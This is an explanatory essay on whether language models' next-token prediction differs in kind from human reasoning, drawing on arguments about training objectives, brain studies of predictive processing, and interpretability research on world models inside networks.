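# Human reasoning in language and next-token prediction: whether they differ in kind, and what the comparison with children shows

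## What next-token prediction is, and what a difference in kind would be

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training by learning to predict what comes next in a text. Many people conclude that such a program cannot reason, or that what it does differs in kind from human reasoning. Others answer that humans also learn by predicting, and that the difference is smaller than it looks.

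An early version of this dispute dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that had learned from eight million web pages and could continue almost any opening text. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) that GPT-2 does something like what the brain does, since people also fill in "Luke, I am your ___" before they notice any question. Given a prompt about two heroes from *The Lord of the Rings* and some orcs, GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, which the prompt had not mentioned, though it was inconsistent about whether there was one Ring or two. A machine learning researcher objected to Alexander that GPT-2 was only "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet and gives back a slurry. Alexander responded that the same description would be true of a person, using the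 researcher's mother as his example (SSC Podcast, 2019).

Alexander argued that GPT-2 and human writers all blend experience, and that "the difference is how finely we blend it". He compared this to degrees of plagiarism. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, a more careful one swaps a few words, a still more careful one recasts the sentence, and the most careful keeps only the concept, which nobody calls plagiarism. *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, a digest of his post, includes the extreme case of such a program with near-infinite text and computing power. The simplest way for it to predict the next line of a proof would probably be to contain a model of mathematics itself. A later essay, *Against LLM Reductionism*, disputes a premise Alexander had granted, arguing that "pattern matcher" is a bad description of these models.

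The ladder is a claim about what happens inside the program, but Alexander's evidence for it in 2019 was the text the program produced. To assess the claim further, we need to know what the training consists of.

### Tokens, loss and generation

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2 had 50,257, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to Pietsch (2026) in *Words as Difference Makers*. The model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the text so far as input and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

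Training compares those probabilities with text that already exists. Take the words "The glass fell on the stone floor and", and suppose that the next token in the document is "broke". The model pays a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "broke". If it gave 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. If it gave 0.1, the penalty is 2.30, and if it gave 1, the penalty is zero. The average of these penalties over all T tokens of a text is the loss:

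L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". After each batch of text, training adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This is next-token prediction, and the model learns things from the text at this stage only because they lower the loss.

The loss does not directly measure meaning or truth. If the document has "broke", probability given to "shattered" raises the loss as much as the same probability given to "sang". If the glass in some story bounces, training on that story makes "bounced" more likely. Misplaced confidence also raises the loss. Suppose that 60% of the texts with this opening continue with "broke" and 40% with "bounced". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that gives them 0.9 and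 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each word, which is the same as matching the truth only where the texts are true.

Predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that, with logarithms to base 2, the penalty for a token is the number of bits a perfect code would need to store it. Greene used three open models from the Qwen3 series to compress news articles from 2026. The articles were published about a year after the models were released, so the models were unlikely to have them stored. The standard program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text, while the smallest model needed 0.80 and the largest 0.60. These figures exclude the size of the models, which are far larger than the articles, so they don't show an efficient way to store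 news. But the models could not have compressed the articles this well if they could only reproduce stored passages, so what a model learns in training must carry over to text it has not seen.

To generate text, software runs the same model in a loop. The model gives probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end. The software does not always pick the most likely token, and Pietsch notes that the most human-like text comes from occasionally choosing less probable ones.

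### Base models and post-training

A model that has had only this training is a base model, and it behaves unlike any chatbot. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2. It did not answer. It carried on the sentence with an invented politician, "the first president ever to resign under fire", because on the web such a phrase more often leads to further description than to a name. (GPT-2 is also very weak by current standards, as Piper admits.)

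Developers therefore put the base model through post-training, which is further training on chosen examples, on human ratings, or on rewards for correct results. In the last method, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model receives a task such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code to repair. It writes many attempts, a program checks the results, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, compares two chess programs. One learned from a database of grandmaster games and predicts the move a grandmaster would play. The other has explored games of its own and picks the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but only the first predicts what a person would play. Similarly, a model after reinforcement learning still assigns a probability to every token, but that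 probability is no longer purely a forecast of what an existing document contains.

Current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) measures the effect of this on school arithmetic problems, using the open model Qwen3-32B. When the model had to predict the answer straight from the question, its probabilities were about as spread out as they are over ordinary English prose. When it predicted each token of worked solutions written by people, the spread was roughly ten times smaller than in prose. Written steps therefore replace one very uncertain prediction with a series of more certain ones, though a model can be confident in a wrong step. A model generates its steps token by token in the same loop, which is why *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that GPT-5.1 remains a token-completion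 model despite its "reasoning".

Text is also no longer the only input. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists visual perception among the model's strengths, and Piper describes Claude finding a screenshot of a crashed video game, reading the error message and fixing the fault.

People disagree about how much of a finished model's ability comes from predicting text and how much from the work done afterward. Piper credits almost all of the intelligent behavior to the later work. A reader replied under the article that post-training only shifts the predictions, and that nearly all the information is in the base model. OpenAI's chief scientist is closer to the reader's view. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the other methods as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

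The loss figures that Pachocki published with that essay allow a partial check. They cover OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of the company's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and longer reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. For models whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as frontier capability (52%, with a range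 of 35% to 75%).

These are shares of the recent progress, not of the whole ability, so they don't refute Pachocki. Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model can already produce occasionally. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that prediction gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it, which fits both sets of facts. The shares are also changing again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before.

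### Degree and kind

A difference is one of degree if more data, computing power or practice of the same sort would remove it, and one of kind if not. GPT-2's confusion over the number of Rings was a difference of degree, since larger models of the same design get such details right.

McGoldrick's two chess programs, by contrast, differ in kind. With more grandmaster games, the database program gets better at predicting grandmasters' moves, including their blunders. Even with unlimited games, it would not choose the winning move, as the other program does, in positions where grandmasters usually go wrong, because a perfect prediction would repeat their mistake. Yet in most positions the two programs would play the same move. A difference in kind can therefore be nearly invisible in the answers, while a huge gap in test scores can be a matter of degree.

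Whether a difference is one of kind depends heavily on what counts as data "of the same sort". If photographs count as a new sort of data, a model trained only on text might differ in kind from a person in some respect where a model that also takes images does not. People who make general claims about "language models" often overlook this.

### Five senses of the question

Human reasoning and a language model's could differ in kind in training objective, internal mechanism, source of evidence, reference to the world, or way of learning. Writers on both sides conflate these differences. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that the way a model combines pieces of text lacks "any genuine reasoning" and that the model has no goals of its own, and calls the divergence from human thought "irreconcilable". The first claim is about mechanism and the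 second is about aims, so each needs its own evidence. Alexander's 2019 post moved from the premise that brains and GPT-2 both predict to the opposite conclusion, that they are not doing different things.

The training objective is whatever the learning process pushes the system towards. For a base model, it is the loss above. Nobody wrote one down for people, but according to the theory of predictive processing, the brain learns by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors. If so, the two objectives are similar, though perhaps not identical. Even if they differ in kind, the finished systems may work the same way, because the objective determines which results training favors but not how the system produces them. For example, one network could learn to add by predicting the next token in pages of correct sums, and another by earning a reward for each correct total. Both may end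 up adding column by column and carrying the one.

A system's internal mechanism is the series of steps that lead from question to answer. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which compares people and models in strategic situations, locates the difference between them here. On its account, people work out a strategy with limited mental resources and so miss the ideal answer in characteristic ways, while a model retrieves worked-out solutions from its training text. Researchers can look inside models to investigate whether they mostly retrieve. But people also differ from one another in whether they retrieve or compute an answer. Asked for six times seven, an adult recalls 42, while a child adds seven six times. Their mechanisms differ, and drilling the adult in recall will never turn it into addition. Still, the two may have had the same lessons, and they mean the same number.

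Systems can differ in their source of evidence, that is, in what information reaches them. A soldier at Gettysburg knew the American Civil War by sight and sound. A historian born a century later knows it only from documents, and reading more of them will never give the historian a memory of the battle. Their evidence therefore differs in kind. It does not follow that the historian reasons by a different mechanism or that the historian's words refer to a different war, and the historian may well be the better judge of the war's causes.

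Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it is about. A shopkeeper who adds 17 apples to 25 apples is thinking about apples. If an adding machine does the sum, the digits on its wheels stand for apples only because the shopkeeper uses them that way, and doing more sums would not change that. But the machine still carries the one, just as the shopkeeper does on paper. Similarly, showing that a model's words refer to nothing would not by itself show that its inferences work differently from ours.

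The way of learning covers how a system gets from its evidence to its abilities: how many examples it needs, whether it can try things out and see what happens, and how much structure it starts with. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed GPT-2 as part of an old debate about starting structure. Nativists hold that the human mind starts with much inborn structure, and empiricists hold that experience supplies nearly everything. A model that starts from random numbers and is trained on internet text looks like a test of the empiricist view. But even if one ability were entirely inborn and another entirely learned, that wouldn't settle whether the finished abilities differ in kind. A foal walks within hours of birth, using what it inherited, while a child needs about a year and many falls. Once they can walk, both stay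 upright by sensing when they tilt and correcting for it.

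## Does being trained to predict make a system only a predictor?

Many arguments about language models go straight from how the models learned to what they can do. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) objects to the argument that language models are next-token predictors and therefore cannot do some task, have no real cognition or are just guessing. Tyler Austin Harper argued along these lines in The Atlantic in 2025. Kelsey Piper, replying in The Argument, quotes his claim that the programs write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word.

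Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Developers trained the model only to predict text.
2. A system that has learned only to predict text tracks nothing except which words go together.
3. Reasoning takes more than tracking which words go together.
4. So the model does not reason.

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

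### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers trained base models only to predict text, but that is not true of the chatbots Harper was writing about. McGoldrick explains that base training makes a token more likely because it came next in an existing text, while reinforcement learning makes a token more likely because it was part of a successful attempt. Base training therefore makes a mistake more likely when thousands of people make it in print, but reinforcement learning makes it less likely if it leads to wrong results.

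McGoldrick's two chess programs, one imitating grandmasters and the other playing to win, show how much this matters. Suppose that in some position 70% of grandmasters capture a pawn, which wins 10% of games, and 30% retreat, which wins 50%. The imitator gives the capture a probability of 70%, while the program that plays the position repeatedly and learns from the results will come to retreat.

A pure predictor can do better than this if it has the right cue. Suppose each game record opens with the result, and the result here is a win for White. Grandmasters capture and then win in 7% of games, and retreat and then win in 15%, so the predictor now gives the retreat a probability of about 0.68. It plays this position better than the average grandmaster, without any training on rewards. But it still weighs moves by how often winners made them. If grandmasters never consider the best move,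 the cue will hardly help, while a program that experiments can find that move. McGoldrick's winning program is an idealization that has explored every possible game, but real programs that learned by playing against themselves, such as AlphaZero, are far stronger than any human.

The reader who told Piper that post-training only shifts a model's predictions was therefore right that the model still outputs predictions, but shifting them towards whatever earns a reward changes the objective. A defender of the argument can still limit it to base models and add that later training only steers abilities they already have. The argument then depends on the premise that predicting text can produce only word associations.

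### The objective and the thoughts it leads to

*In defense of stochastic parrots* gives a simple version of that premise. (A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without grasping what they mean.) In this account, which its author calls overly simplistic yet defensible, the model guesses a hidden word and records each wrong guess in a "statistical word ledger". A literal ledger of sequences could not work, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens, and the ledger would have no entry for most of the sequences in a new document. The model must have learned something more general, and the premise assumes that this is still only knowledge of which words go together.

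In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that the assumption that a system trained to predict is only a predictor confuses the process that shaped the system with the system's thoughts. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction. The genome could not hold everything a person needs, such as the vocabulary of their native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. Yet somebody working on a math problem is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can even decide to take a vow of celibacy. Similarly, next-token prediction can shape a model whose internal steps are not about which token is likely to come next.

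Alexander admits that this analogy is slightly off. Evolution, the outermost process that shaped humans, corresponds to the AI company, which wants a profitable product. Next-token prediction corresponds to learning within a lifetime, which he thinks consists largely of predicting sensory input. A child learns to add partly because adding is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". He calls this an oversimplification, but the child does end up doing addition, and doing it does not feel like predicting a teacher.

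Alexander's argument shows that an objective does not determine a mechanism, but it doesn't show that any particular model reasons, since a system could also lower its loss with a large stock of shallow associations. *Against LLM Reductionism* similarly claims only that we can't infer from the training objective alone how a model functions or which advanced abilities can arise from it. The analogy with evolution also has a gap. Surviving and raising children takes food, shelter and allies, so it is easy to see why selection would favor general problem-solving, but it is less obvious why training to predict text would.

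### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) gives a reason in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He imagines a list somewhere on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The list's writer could pick the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. A model reads the line from left to right, so it sees the product first and has to find the factors.

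The line "2881, 43, 67" gives a product and its two prime factors, with each number as a single token and the smaller prime always first. A model that has learned only that two-digit primes follow the product might spread its probability evenly over all 21 of them. Its penalty for "43" is then the natural logarithm of 21, or 3.04. A model that has also learned how the size of the product limits the size of the primes can narrow the choice to six (31, 37, 41, 43, 47 and 53), which reduces the penalty to 1.79. Only a model that in effect factors 2881 can bring the penalty close to zero. Shortcuts therefore reduce the penalty, but they leave room for improvement until the model can do the arithmetic.

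Yudkowsky did not expect language models to do this with large primes. He argued that the objective keeps favoring more ability after the model has matched the people who wrote the text. For example, the results section of a scientific paper reports what the experimenters could not foresee, and a model has to predict a verse one token at a time even if its author took an hour to write it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point against the common belief that a model trained on human text can't surpass the smartest human writers.

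However, the difficulty of a task doesn't tell us what a system learns from it. Imagine a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. The game is in one sense extremely hard, because perfect play requires breaking the code. But a program that wins a third of its games, the rate for random play, has learned nothing. One of the replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes a related complaint, that Yudkowsky's examples establish what the training task is but not what the trained model is. The examples do establish that reasoning lowers the loss when a model can acquire it, but finding out whether a given model has acquired it requires examining that model.

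Yudkowsky thought that because models have a different and harder task than humans do, it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. That doesn't follow, because a model has limited resources, and the least demanding way to predict a person is sometimes to do what the person does. For example, the simplest way to predict a pupil's answers to addition problems is to add correctly if the pupil does, and to add without carrying if the pupil always forgets to carry.

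The list of primes also shows that the phrase "which words go together" is ambiguous. In a narrow sense, two words go together if they often occur near each other in existing text, which "2881" and "43" may never have done. In a wide sense, a word goes with a text if it is what would come next, so "43" can go with "2881". Reasoning certainly takes more than tracking which words go together in the narrow sense, but the training objective doesn't limit a model to that. A good predictor does track which words go together in the wide sense, but this includes finding prime factors, and it is no longer clear that reasoning takes more. The argument looks convincing only because one premise uses the narrow sense while the other can be read in the wide sense. Someone might still say that real reasoning also needs consciousness, or words that refer to things, but that is a separate claim, and how the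 model was trained doesn't establish it.

### Prediction in the brain

If human brains also learn by predicting, the argument would seem to show that people don't reason either. This is why predictive processing (also called predictive coding) comes up so often in the debate.

The theory treats the brain as a series of levels, with raw sensation at the bottom and more general knowledge higher up. As *Processing of Degraded Speech in Brain Disorders* describes it, higher areas send down a prediction of what the level below should register. The lower level compares the prediction with the input, and the difference is the prediction error. The brain gives the error more weight when the input is reliable and less when it is noisy. If the error is large enough to stand out from the noise, the higher level revises its model so that the next prediction fits better. A minimal version of one revision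 is:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (input − old estimate)

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. A listener who expects a voice pitched at 200 hertz and hears 220 would revise the estimate to 218 in a quiet room, if w is 0.9, but only to 202 in a loud one, if w is 0.1. Over a longer time, the same errors change the connections between neurons. This slower change is the part that resembles training a language model.

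A badly distorted recording of a sentence becomes intelligible at once if the listener reads the sentence while it plays. *Predictive processing increases intelligibility of acoustically distorted speech* gives the predictive coding explanation, which is that the written words improve the brain's prediction and so reduce its error. There is also evidence of prediction in other animals. In *Constructing the hierarchy of predictive auditory sequences in the marmoset brain*, researchers played regular sequences of sounds to marmoset monkeys and sometimes left a sound out. The monkeys' brains responded to the missing sound even though there was no input at that moment, which is hard to explain without an expectation.

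Neither result shows that people predict the next word, as a language model does. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They fitted a statistical model to estimate brain activity from the embeddings, then tested it on words they had held back. From a word's embedding, the statistical model could estimate brain activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, the activity before the actual word began fitted the word GPT-2 had predicted. Activity also rose about 400 milliseconds after a surprising word began. The researchers concluded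 that the brain, like GPT-2, is constantly predicting the next word.

Neighboring words carry information about each other. If the next word is "Holmes", the current word is probably "Sherlock". So even before "Holmes" is spoken, its embedding could match brain activity just because the brain is processing "Sherlock". In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating the analysis with the brain activity replaced, first by fixed embeddings of the words the listener was hearing and then by the sound of the recording. Neither can predict anything, but the embedding of the upcoming word still matched the earlier signal in both cases, and matched it better when the word was predictable. For the sound recording, the effect survived the corrections that Goldstein and colleagues had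 used to rule out such explanations.

This makes the 800 milliseconds much weaker evidence. It may also weaken the result about wrong guesses, since GPT-2 bases its guesses on the words the listener has just heard. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) gives the original finding somewhat more support, because the early signals remained in its analysis after controls for the links between adjacent words. But it too concludes that the signals do not show the brain activating specific words in advance. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, argues that such correlations cannot settle the matter without causal experiments.

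A larger study, *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023), compared GPT-2's internal activity with brain scans of 304 people listening to stories. The match improved by 23% on average when the researchers added information about upcoming words to GPT-2's activity, and it was best when that information reached eight words ahead, or about three seconds. Frontal areas matched more distant and more abstract predictions than areas near the ear did. If this is right, the brain predicts at several levels and distances at once, whereas a next-token objective scores only the next token. However, a model may well need to anticipate further ahead to get that token right.

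Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, doubt that such matches show a shared objective. They measured how well 97 representations of language from various programs matched the brain activity of five people listening to podcasts. Representations that were better for predicting the next word matched the brain better (a correlation of 0.85), but so did those that were more useful for many language tasks (0.86) or for translating English into German (0.78). None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so the last result is unlikely to mean that their brains were translating. More likely, any system that handles language well picks up features such as parts of speech and topic, and a brain will share those features whatever its objective is.

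Their comparison of layers inside GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the last ones are best at predicting the next word. The layers that best matched brain activity were 60% to 80% of the way through. In the smaller of the two models, the only one where they checked, the last layer explained no brain activity beyond what the best layer already explained. Antonello and Huth don't regard this as evidence against predictive coding, which may operate on concepts rather than words, or at a scale too fine for scanners to resolve.

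Brains therefore probably predict a great deal, but nobody has shown that people learn language mainly by predicting the next word. Alexander's comparison between the two kinds of learning depends on something like this stronger claim, but his distinction between an objective and a mechanism does not, because evolution already provides an example of that distinction.

### How well people predict tokens

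People are bad at next-token prediction, the task that base models train on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in ordinary web text and saw the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with 125 million parameters, very small even by 2022 standards, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

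Part of the gap arises because tokens can be fragments of words, which people aren't used to predicting. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, though this also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. In a second experiment, players saw two candidate tokens and stated how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than small models, but some found the scoring confusing, and the method penalizes anyone who is bad at stating odds.

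The people in this study could write far more coherently than GPT-2, which suggests that predicting text and writing it are different skills. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and track details that don't affect whether the text is coherent. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, and it means a model can be superhuman at its training task but much worse than people at tasks people care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that such models might still be poor at planning, and that their scores may partly reflect how many facts the models store.

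The game doesn't rule out that prediction plays a part in how people learn. A model receives the tokens directly and has trained on this exact task, while a player has to read a screen, settle on a guess and type it. The predictions in predictive processing are mostly unconscious, and many concern sounds or meanings, so a listener may be unable to report them. Goldstein and colleagues also had 50 people guess each word of their podcast's transcript. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". This measures deliberate guessing, and we don't have a comparable score for any predictions the brain makes automatically.

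### Where the comparison with people fails

Even if predictive processing is entirely correct, a brain and a base model have different objectives. People predict sensations, and words are only a small part of those. Someone who knocks a glass off a table expects a crash and then hears whether it comes, whereas a base model's predictions are checked against what a writer chose to put down. Slate Star Codex noted in 2019 that prediction is not all the brain does, and Astral Codex Ten calls the prediction of sensations a close but inexact counterpart of next-token prediction.

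People also act on what they sense. If a kettle might be hot, a person can hold a hand near it to find out, and can change what comes next by moving the hand away. In base training, the next token is already fixed, and the model's output cannot change it or obtain a more informative one. This is a difference in kind, because more text would not remove it. But it applies to the training of base models, not to every system built from them. In reinforcement learning, the model's own tokens determine what happens next, as when it runs a piece of code, reads the error message and tries something else.

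A reader at Astral Codex Ten raised motives as another difference, saying that people don't just predict their next word but have a reason for saying it and can judge it before they speak. Prediction alone does not explain such reasons very well, since a person who wanted only to avoid prediction errors could sit in a dark, silent room where nothing surprising happens. Defenders of predictive processing answer that the body has its own expectations, such as being fed and warm, so hunger in the dark room would count as an error. A base model's loss includes no such bodily expectations, because it depends only on the text. Reinforcement learning does train a model to achieve results, and a finished model can check a draft before answering, but developers choose the rewards and the model has no body to keep alive.

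These differences affect what a system reasons about and why, but they matter much less to whether the steps from a question to an answer count as reasoning.

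## What has been found inside language models

Whether a model reasons or only associates words depends on the computation that produces each token. Researchers can record every number inside a network as it runs, change some of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a human brain. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, but these numbers have no labels. Training determines what they represent, and researchers have to work that out afterward.

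Researchers studying language models' internals mostly combine two methods. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some fact from a network's activations. If it also works on texts it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain that fact, although the network may not use it. An intervention changes the activations to see whether the output changes to match. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked how pleased the reviewer was, and researchers could make the network write favorable or unfavorable text by fixing that unit's value.

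### World models, lookup tables and heuristics

Suppose a coin is under the left of three cups. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the left and right cups, and a network has to output the coin's final position. The answer is the middle, and the network could reach it in different ways. A lookup table would store the answer for each list of swaps, but there are about 3.5 billion possible lists of 20 swaps, so the table would have no entry for most new lists. A heuristic is a shortcut, such as choosing the cup that the last swap didn't move. That gives the right answer here, but it fails whenever the last swap moves the coin. A world model would represent where the coin is and update this after each swap.

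Li and colleagues turn this idea into a condition that researchers can test:

g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the situation, α(w) is the text that describes it, and f is the part of the network that turns the text into activations. φ(w) is a simplified description of the situation, such as the coin's position after the latest swap. The network contains a world model if some simple function g can compute φ(w) from the activations, at least approximately. g must be simple, for example a weighted sum, because a complicated function could track the swaps itself, and its success would not be evidence that the network had tracked them.

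Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can read the description directly from the text, since otherwise the network need not have worked anything out. The same must hold for the output, since otherwise the network might contain the description only because the task requires it. The world model is causal only if changing it changes the output as expected. On this definition, perfect answers don't prove that a network has a world model, since a table of move sequences could predict every position in tic-tac-toe. A network that has a world model can also give wrong answers, because it may rely on heuristics as well.

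### A game board that nobody showed the network

The best-known example of a world model in a network comes from *Emergent World Representations*, a 2022 study that Kenneth Li also led. In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip any discs they trap. The researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves, and it learned to predict the next one. They never showed it a board or gave it the rules. Yet they could use probes to tell from its activations which squares were empty and who held the others. When they changed the activations to represent a disc as the opposite color, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach, which is hard to explain if the network had only memorized sequences.

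Li and colleagues note that later studies found the network used a variety of brittle heuristics as well as its board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the training games matter too. It compares a network trained on randomly generated games with one trained on championship games, checking whether each predicts the same moves after different openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games treated most such openings as different and failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. Champions play only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network can probably predict their moves well enough from habits that are absent from random games.

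### Steps traced inside Claude

Othello is far simpler than the world people write about, and a network that plays it is not a language model. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The researchers built a copy of the model that was easier to interpret because its parts correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how those parts influenced one another. They then checked the results by altering activity inside the original model.

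Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated a representation of Texas, which together with "capital" led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. A stored, direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed, so the model combined an inference with a shortcut.

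In a second case, the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". The representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed it, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted "green", the model ended the line with "green". Base training scores only one token at a time, but this model had learned to choose a word several tokens ahead and write towards it.

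To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One narrowed the total to a range of about ten numbers around 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find only the last digit of the total, 5. Together, these give 95. People sometimes check a sum in a similar way, but the model neither looked up the whole sum nor used the method children learn at school.

Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the same model breaks lines in fixed-width text (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*). The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so to break a line correctly it has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. The researchers found representations of the count and the width, and parts of the model that compare the two.

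These findings show that a language model can combine facts, plan and keep count, but not how often it does so. The researchers chose the cases, and Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### A street map with impossible roads

Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as a start, a destination and the turns in between. The networks' top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time.

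However, checking whether moves are legal is a weak test. Suppose players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the grid, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because few columns are ever full. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on random routes scored 50% on this test, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 10%.

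The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the first network's routes. Some streets ran in physically impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors could not fully explain the network's map. When the researchers replaced only 1% of turns with detours, the share of valid routes from the network that had learned shortest routes fell from 99% to about two-thirds. Language models had a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that had a single solution, but when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could follow.

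Vafa and colleagues had inferred the map from the routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network that had learned from random routes and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's current position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then changed the represented position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose the move that leads to the destination from the new position, which it never did without the change. The network also represented the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

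The network made these errors because it lost track of its location. It represents about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in the same activations. When a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, which is rare in training, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal only at the other intersection, like a driver who knows the city but is wrong about which corner he has reached. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63% to 72%.

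The criticism by Vafa and colleagues is stronger for the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections from those networks. All the networks had the same objective, so the objective cannot explain why these lacked an accurate map. Training on more varied routes was enough to produce one, so the difference is one of degree.

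### A wrong law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also explains falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it accurately predicted orbits in systems it had not seen. They then briefly trained it to predict the force on a planet. If it had already represented Newton's law, it should have needed few examples. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical force law that changed from one set of data to another.

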